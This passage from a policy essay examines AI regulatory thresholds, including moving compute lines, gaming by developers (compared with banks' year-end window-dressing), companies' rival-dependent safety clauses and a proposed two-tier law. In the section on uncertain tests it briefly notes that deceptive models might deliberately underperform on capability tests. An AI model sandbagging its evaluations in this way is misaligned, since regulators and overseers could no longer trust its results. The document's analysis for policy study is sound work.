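They also rely on reputation, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This should deter large drops. But a model just above the line may need to lose only a point or two on one test to fall below it, which customers would hardly notice. Reputation also doesn't deter a company that keeps a model for internal use.

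Hobbhahn and colleagues think under-elicitation is unlikely on question-and-answer tests but easier on tests of longer tasks, where results depend on the tools the model has. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a developer who wanted a low score could lower it a lot.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

AI companies have written conditions about competitors into their own safety rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that of the thirteen organizations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

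Under a clause dating from April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards for dangerous capabilities if a rival develops or releases a model with those capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support its claim.

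Anthropic has broadened the conditions under which it can relax its safety commitments. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, so the commitment, like a record rule, applies only to a company that is ahead.

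Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such conditions reliably. A company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not increase total risk. Capability is hard to judge even in a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold.

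Total risk may also rise when a second company lowers its safeguards, even if a less protected model is already available. Someone planning an attack might not know about the first model or might combine the two. Accidents such as bad medical advice increase with the number of users. If each of two poorly controlled models has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, the total probability is about 2 percent.

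Small increases in risk also compound. If ten companies each raise total risk by 5 percent, which each considers too small to matter, total risk rises by 63 percent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise warns that comparing risk with competitors could lead companies to collectively weaken their standards.

A relative standard can also raise safety. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The safest technology in use therefore sets the requirement, whereas the AI companies' clauses let standards follow the least careful competitor.

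These policies show that companies want to be able to respond to rivals that take fewer precautions, but not that companies would game a law. Williams and colleagues analyze what the clauses permit and give no example of a company using one. A company can rewrite its own policy but not a statute, and a law that binds every competitor removes much of the reason for the clauses. Google DeepMind states in its framework that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones, which is an argument for a general law.

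A relative line would partly undo this benefit. The exempt follower could be the kind of rival described in OpenAI's clause, with a dangerous model and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI would still have its legal duties, but it could drop precautions that went beyond them, so exempting the follower could also weaken protection at the leader.

### How banks shrink at the end of the year

Nobody has yet measured how companies respond to a relative threshold in AI law, but researchers have studied a similar rule for banks. In 2016, regulators began phasing in a requirement that the world's most systemically important banks hold extra capital. The amount depends on a score, which under the international rules is roughly the bank's share of global activity across 13 areas, in hundredths of a percent. The cutoffs are fixed at 130, 230, 330 and so on. Crossing one usually raises the capital requirement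 by 0.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, or €2.5 billion for a bank with €500 billion of them.

Much of the data describes a single day at the end of the financial year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking briefly. Suppose the score is one market share and global activity is 10,000 units. A bank with 232 units is above the cutoff of 230. If it sheds 5 units in late December and buys them back in January, it scores 227 and needs less capital. Because the measure is relative, a bank's score can also rise when other banks shrink. If they shed 100 units in total, a bank that keeps its 229 units scores 231 and needs more capital.

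Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested whether banks do this, using quarterly data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks that expected to be just below a cutoff with banks that were above one or far away. Before the capital requirement took effect, both groups reduced their derivatives similarly at year-end. Afterward, the banks just below a cutoff made significantly larger cuts. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for size, business model, capital and location.

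The effect was large, even though the volume of over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that banks trade privately, makes up less than 7 percent of a bank's score. Banks' efforts to lower their scores explained about half of the year-end fall in these derivatives. That half was about €30 trillion in notional value, the sum on which payments are based. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, a later summary by the same researchers, put it at 3 to 5 percent of global activity. The evidence for repos, a form of short-term borrowing, was weaker.

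Year-end reductions also appear to have changed which banks had to comply. Naylor and colleagues cite a study of EU banks from 2014 to 2020, which estimated that the reductions lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks and allowed three to avoid designation. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022) found larger reductions at banks with more to gain and with balance sheets that were easier to adjust.

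This is good evidence that companies near a legal threshold change whatever the regulator measures, but it does not show how much of the gaming comes from the relative score. The cutoffs are fixed, and American banks usually face a stricter US method that multiplies their activity by fixed coefficients instead of comparing it with a global total. A relative score may make precise gaming harder. Banks can't know the global total in advance, so those that reduced their activity most seem to have aimed for a safe margin below the cutoff.

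The method also does not apply directly to training compute, because a developer cannot undo a training run in December and repeat it in January. It applies better to quantities tied to a date or period, such as a model's rank on its release day, its score on a test day or a company's revenue in a calendar year.

### Measuring over a period

Bank regulators have mainly responded by replacing year-end values with averages. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, proposed yearly averages in March 2024. The Federal Reserve's proposed *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (March 2026) would do the same for certain US indicators. Evidence from a separate limit on bank borrowing suggests that averaging helps. EU banks could report their position at the end of each quarter, while other countries required daily averages. Naylor and colleagues cite research showing that EU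 banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

The drawback is more reporting, and the companies may dispute how often to measure. ISDA (the derivatives industry's trade association) and two other groups asked the Federal Reserve to use monthly instead of daily values for derivatives. They argued that banks regularly cancel out offsetting contracts, so daily figures would include temporary build-ups and overstate the total.

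An AI regulator could average several test results or set its threshold from a year of data. This would make it harder to benefit from one well-timed release or one poor test result, but it would do little against a developer that stays just below the threshold all year.

The Federal Reserve also proposed reducing the sudden increases in required capital at each cutoff, so that a bank gains less by staying just below one. This is easier with capital than with AI duties. A regulator can require 0.1 percent more capital, but a model with half the necessary protection against theft may be no safer than one with none.

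### No exemption without a safety finding

A law could let the line rise only after the regulator has found that the models it would exempt are safe enough. If S is the largest amount of training compute for which the regulator has made such a finding, the line is

L = min(F/10, S)

where F is the largest training run. Suppose that in the two-firm example the regulator has cleared models up to 2×10^26 FLOP. The leader's run of 10^28 would then raise the line only to 2×10^26, and the follower's model of 9×10^26 would have full duties. Overstating a run would not help either, because a larger F cannot raise the line above S.

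A narrower rule that keeps covered models covered until the regulator clears them would not solve the fast-follower problem, because the follower's model is new and was never covered. The rule would only keep older models from dropping out.

Clearing models takes the regulator time. If 15 new models a year come near the frontier and the regulator clears none for three years, 45 are still covered. The regulator also has reason to be slow, since the public would blame it for clearing a dangerous model but would hardly notice a delay. If it is slow, the threshold could become fixed in practice. A deadline for each decision would help, but the law would have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Old findings also become less reliable as training methods improve.

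### Lagged lines

A threshold based on last year's largest run removes the immediate reward for most of these tactics. In the example, the follower's model of 9×10^26 FLOP would stay covered for a year after the leader's new run. False reports and published weights would also take a year to raise the threshold, giving the regulator time to check the figures. But a lag covers more models in normal times, as shown earlier, and a follower that waits long enough still becomes exempt.

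### Anti-avoidance clauses

Specific counting rules can stop some evasion. A law could add up the compute several companies put into the same model. The AI Diffusion Rule did part of this by counting the operations used to generate synthetic data. Such rules are predictable, but they work only against methods the drafters thought of.

A general clause could let the regulator disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid the duties. It would cover new methods of avoidance, but the regulator would have to prove the purpose. A developer that stops at 9.5×10^25 FLOP can say it wanted to save money, and one that releases a model in April instead of March can say it needed more time. The clause would be most useful against split training runs, where contracts and emails may show why the companies divided the work. A relative rule would also need penalties for overstating compute, which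 a law with a fixed threshold can do without.

### Discretion to designate

Regulators can also have the power to cover a model below the threshold. Bank supervisors can raise a bank's capital requirement above what its score implies, and the criteria for lowering it are stricter. Naylor and colleagues noticed that banks just above a cutoff reduced their activity less than banks just below one. They suggest that the banks above may have expected supervisors to move them back up if they fell below it. If that is right, the power discourages gaming even when supervisors don't use it.

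The European Commission has a similar power under the AI Act. It could use this power against a fast follower whose model is dangerous but was trained with too little compute to trigger the presumption. But companies can't be sure in advance whether they will have duties, and rivals or governments can lobby for or against a designation.

The regulator also has to know that the model exists. Caputo argues that the AI Act implicitly depends on regulators being able to follow a few leading companies, and that this would break down if many more reached the frontier. Fast followers are often smaller or newer than the leaders, so a regulator with the power to designate will miss many of them unless exempt developers also have to report what they are training.

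## Combining fixed capability floors with a moving top tier

A law with one threshold, fixed or moving, applies all its duties at the same point, while a two-tier law would split them between two thresholds. The lower tier starts at a fixed capability floor, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon or to carry out a cyberattack without human direction. Its duties apply to every model that reaches the floor, however many better models exist. The upper tier moves with the frontier and adds costly duties, such as outside evaluation before release, for the few models near the top.

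A fixed floor addresses an objection that Brundage raised in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If the EU keeps raising its threshold, it will concentrate on the riskiest systems, but more and more of the models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks. Brundage hopes that society will learn to cope with AI that can hack or help make weapons, so that regulators can shift from absolute to relative thresholds, but he calls this an unproven hypothesis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns that when companies judge risk against a shifting baseline, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. With a floor, a government doesn't have to assume that defenses will improve on schedule.

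### Which duties suit each tier

A two-tier law also needs a way to decide which models to test, so it has three triggers in practice.

| Trigger | Suitable duties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute filter | Notify the regulator, protect the weights for the time being, run standard tests | The developer knows the figure before training, and the duties are cheap |
| Fixed capability floor | Safeguards against the specific misuse, protection against theft, monitoring, incident reports | The danger does not shrink when someone else trains a better model |
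| Moving top tier | Open-ended outside evaluation before release, reports on internal use, deeper audits | New abilities tend to appear there first, and few people can test for them |

The shortage of evaluators is a strong reason to keep the top tier small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred full-time staff at specialized organizations work on safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known nonprofits, have about 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 employees, respectively.

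The floor still requires outside evaluators to do some checking of each model's safeguards. Because they already know the danger, they can test whether the model refuses certain requests and whether its filters work. That takes much less effort than searching a new model for abilities nobody has seen before.

### Compute first, then capability

Heim and Koessler propose using the first two triggers in sequence. A compute threshold selects the models that developers must report and test, and the test results determine which safeguards are necessary. If the tests show that a model is harmless, its developer can drop the interim precautions. The principle is that a crude measure of risk should trigger only cheap and reversible duties, while a better measure can justify expensive ones. Other laws also start with a simple filter. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms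 with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds a third measure, the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. The paper considers such estimates too unreliable to decide individual cases, but useful for setting the capability threshold. A government would decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm. It would set the threshold at the capability level where risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. US aviation rules have a limit of this kind, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. As of 2024, AI companies did not appear to have set such a limit.

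*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends compute as an initial filter, but it relies partly on Heim and Koessler, so it adds little independent support.

The top tier uses the size of a training run, a crude sign of danger, to decide which companies need expensive outside evaluation. This seems to conflict with Heim and Koessler's principle, but they allow an exception when a compute threshold is so high that it affects only a few companies with ample resources. If the threshold were fixed, the exception would stop applying as more companies reached it, so the top tier has to move.

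### Who has proposed what

*Frontier AI Auditing* comes close to fully combining fixed floors with a moving top tier. It recommends a basic audit for all developers whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the state of the art, and a more thorough one for the companies closest to the frontier. An appendix suggests adding separate thresholds for specific dangers, so that a specialized model with poor general scores could also need an audit. It doesn't specify those thresholds or whether they would be fixed.

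Measuring distance in time narrows a rule's scope when progress slows. If the best score on a capability index rises 14 points in a year, a system can be 14 points behind the leader and still be in scope. If the best score rises only two points, the limit is two points, and Brundage and colleagues expect that very few systems would be in scope. A stall has the opposite effect under the compute-based distance rule described earlier.

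Other proposals contain parts of the design. Heim and Koessler combine a compute filter with capability thresholds but discuss a moving compute threshold only as a way to update the filter. Koessler and colleagues explain what each kind of threshold is good for but do not include a tier that follows the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes the moving part, a compute threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

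*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls for common minimum thresholds for all companies, which could still set stricter ones for themselves. The thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be floors based on expected harm. A model would cross the threshold for automating AI research if it broke the existing trend in the speed of AI progress, so this threshold is neither a fixed level of ability nor a distance from the frontier.

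### Similar models in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice applies capability tests to models above the AI Act's compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler had recommended. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies to define measurable capability tiers for the main systemic risks and describe the safeguards for each tier. At least one tier must be above what the model can currently do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) praises the Code for making companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, but notes that companies still choose the levels themselves.

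The Code also reduces duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose a company has fully assessed model A, found its cyber risk acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office. It then develops a cheaper model, B. B qualifies for lighter treatment on cyber risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for B to cause harm.
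- B scores no higher than A on benchmarks of general and cyber ability, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- No other known difference would make B materially riskier.

The company then doesn't need outside evaluators for B's cyber risk, but it may still need them for biological risk if B is better than A at biology.

This differs from a frontier-indexed exemption because B's treatment depends on a safety assessment and doesn't change when another company trains a larger model. It also gives fast followers little help, because a company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its architecture and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company has this knowledge of its own models and of any model whose parameters and other necessary information it can access. A follower therefore couldn't normally use a rival's closed model as its reference.

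The weakest part is the treatment of older models. A model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the company relying on it has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The Code has one exemption that does depend on other companies' models. A company doesn't have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than an open-weight one. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption had the same rationale, but the Code's exemption covers only security, so the company must still assess the model and prevent misuse.

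### Company capability levels as floors

The clearest examples of fixed floors are in companies' safety policies. OpenAI's policy sets two levels of cyber capability. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

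OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026, its first model at that level. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Astra on Epoch's index in November, but under OpenAI's definition, a model does not stop being Critical when a rival does better. Anthropic likewise assessed Claude Opus 5.5 against CB-1, one of its fixed thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's wording may still allow the Critical threshold to rise. If companies and governments strengthen their systems, a "hardened" target in 2028 will be harder to attack than one in 2026, so a model will need more ability to reach Critical. Stronger defenses are a better reason to raise the threshold than a rival's progress.

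But a company's floor applies only to that company. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, but neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level in July 2026. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its policy's categories that February, although it continued to test for them. If another company had released a model with Astra's abilities, its policy might not have required the same safeguards. Companies can also relax their policies, as described earlier. A law could make a level like Critical a floor for every company.

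### Four models under three rules

The table extends the earlier example of two firms. The largest training run grows from 10^27 FLOP on the first date to 10^28 FLOP on the second, eighteen months later. The fixed line is at 10^26 FLOP. The indexed line, which also marks the two-tier law's top tier, is a tenth of the largest run. The two-tier law's compute filter is at 10^25 FLOP, and a model meets its capability floor if it can give real help with biological weapons.

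| Model | Training compute | Reaches the floor | Fixed line alone | Indexed line alone | Two-tier law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First date** | | | | | |
| Leader | 10^27 | yes | all duties | all duties | floor and top tier |
| Fast follower | 9×10^25 | no | none | none | notify and test |
| Older model | 4×10^26 | yes | all duties | all duties | floor and top tier |
| Small biological model | 5×10^23 | yes | none | none | floor, if someone tests it |
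| **Second date** | | | | | |
| Leader's new model | 10^28 | yes | all duties | all duties | floor and top tier |
| Follower's new model | 9×10^26 | yes | all duties | none | floor |
| Older model | 4×10^26 | yes | all duties | none | floor |
| Small biological model | 5×10^23 | yes | none | none | floor, if someone tests it |

At the second date, the indexed line exempts three models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The fixed line exempts only the small one, but it requires more outside evaluations. With about 15 new models a year in each order of magnitude, as in Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number that need outside evaluation doubles from 15 a year to 30 under the fixed line and stays at about 15 under the two-tier law. The fixed line would also impose every duty on large, harmless models, although none of the four models in this example is harmless.

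The two-tier law gives the regulator earlier notice of the follower. At the first date, the follower has to report and test a model that turns out to be below the floor, so the regulator knows about the follower before the follower trains a dangerous model.

The follower's second model gets no open-ended outside evaluation, although it is probably more capable than the leader's first model, which got one. Skipping the evaluation is reasonable if the model's dangers are the ones evaluators already found in the leader's models. But it leaves a gap if the follower used different data or methods and its model has a dangerous ability that no floor covers, so the regulator would need the power to order a full evaluation in such cases.

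### The floor also fills up

Because of algorithmic progress, the number of new models reaching a fixed capability floor grows faster than the number exceeding a fixed compute threshold. Suppose both start exactly at the frontier, with the illustrative growth rates used earlier and again 15 new models a year in each order of magnitude. After three years, about 29 new models a year would exceed the compute threshold and about 51 would reach the capability floor.

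Those 51 models would at least have the ability the law is meant to regulate, whereas a compute threshold catches many models only because they are large. The cost per model can also fall, because a developer that has built safeguards against one danger can reuse much of the work, and a route like the Code's for similar models would avoid repeating assessments. The regulator will still need more staff for the floor over time, though not for the top tier.

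The floor should rise only when the danger itself shrinks, and Anterola and colleagues' method suggests how to calculate this. For each type of attack, expected yearly harm is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the damage per success. A model's contribution is the difference between the result with the model and without it.

Suppose a model raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 a year and the success rate from 2 to 3 percent, and each success causes $5 million in damage. Expected harm rises from $100 million to $300 million a year, so the model adds $200 million. If better defenses halve both success rates, it adds only $100 million. A government that limits added harm to $150 million a year could then raise the floor above this model's ability. Anterola and colleagues also adjust the result for how a developer releases the model,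 since open weights can lead to more harm than controlled access.

Real figures are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of their other inputs are assumptions they chose for illustration. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical floor. A government that wants a biological floor now would have to describe the dangerous ability in words, as companies do, and rely on experts to judge whether a model has it.

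### Uncertain tests

Even with a clear floor, it is hard to prove that a model is below it. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers, so a model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it poorly. Companies could also deliberately make their models underperform, or deceptive models could do so on their own.

One reply is to leave a safety margin, as the Code requires, and apply the floor's duties to models that come close to it. But this also puts duties on more harmless models. Suppose developers test 100 models, ten of which are dangerous, and the test misses two of the ten and wrongly flags nine harmless models. A lower threshold might miss only one dangerous model but flag 27 harmless ones, so catching one more dangerous model would put duties on 18 more harmless ones.

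Whether to impose a duty that may prove unnecessary depends on how serious the danger is and what the duty requires. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, a few months of unnecessary safeguards seem a small burden, especially if the developer can remove them after better tests. A ban on release would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

### Dangerous models below the filter

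The small biological model in the example reaches the floor, but the compute filter doesn't select it for testing. A separate, lower filter for biological models, like the one in Executive Order 14110, would catch it but would have the drawbacks described earlier. A law could instead require a short screening test for models of any size trained on particular kinds of data, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses.

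General-purpose models will also fall below the filter as algorithms improve. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, a developer could reach it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months, or about 15 months if the requirement falls sixfold a year. The filter would therefore have to fall over time, even as the top tier rises. Lowering it is easier to defend than lowering a threshold for expensive duties, because it adds only notification, temporary security and standard tests. Eventually, though, the filter would cover so many small developers that even these duties would be a burden, and the regulator would have to rely on spot checks, whistleblowers and the power to designate individual models.

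### Two boundaries to contest

Companies can dispute whether a model reaches the floor and whether it belongs in the top tier. Separate floors for biology and cyberattacks bring the number of boundaries to three, not counting the filter. Each needs its own evidence, and a small company may need a lawyer to find out which duties apply.

But each boundary matters less than it would under a single threshold. A follower that trains with 9×10^26 FLOP to stay below a top tier that starts at 10^27 FLOP avoids the outside evaluation, but still needs safeguards if its model is dangerous. The same is true of a leader that overstates its training run to push its smaller models out of the top tier. Companies therefore gain less by gaming the moving line, although they gain as much as before by hiding a dangerous ability. A regulator with limited staff should spend more time checking test results near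 the floor than arguing over the edge of the top tier.

Brundage and colleagues also mention limiting disputes by letting technically knowledgeable officials grant exemptions quickly. This would suit the top tier, which may include a harmless model only because it is large. At the capability floor, officials would need stronger evidence, because a mistaken exemption could leave a dangerous model without safeguards.
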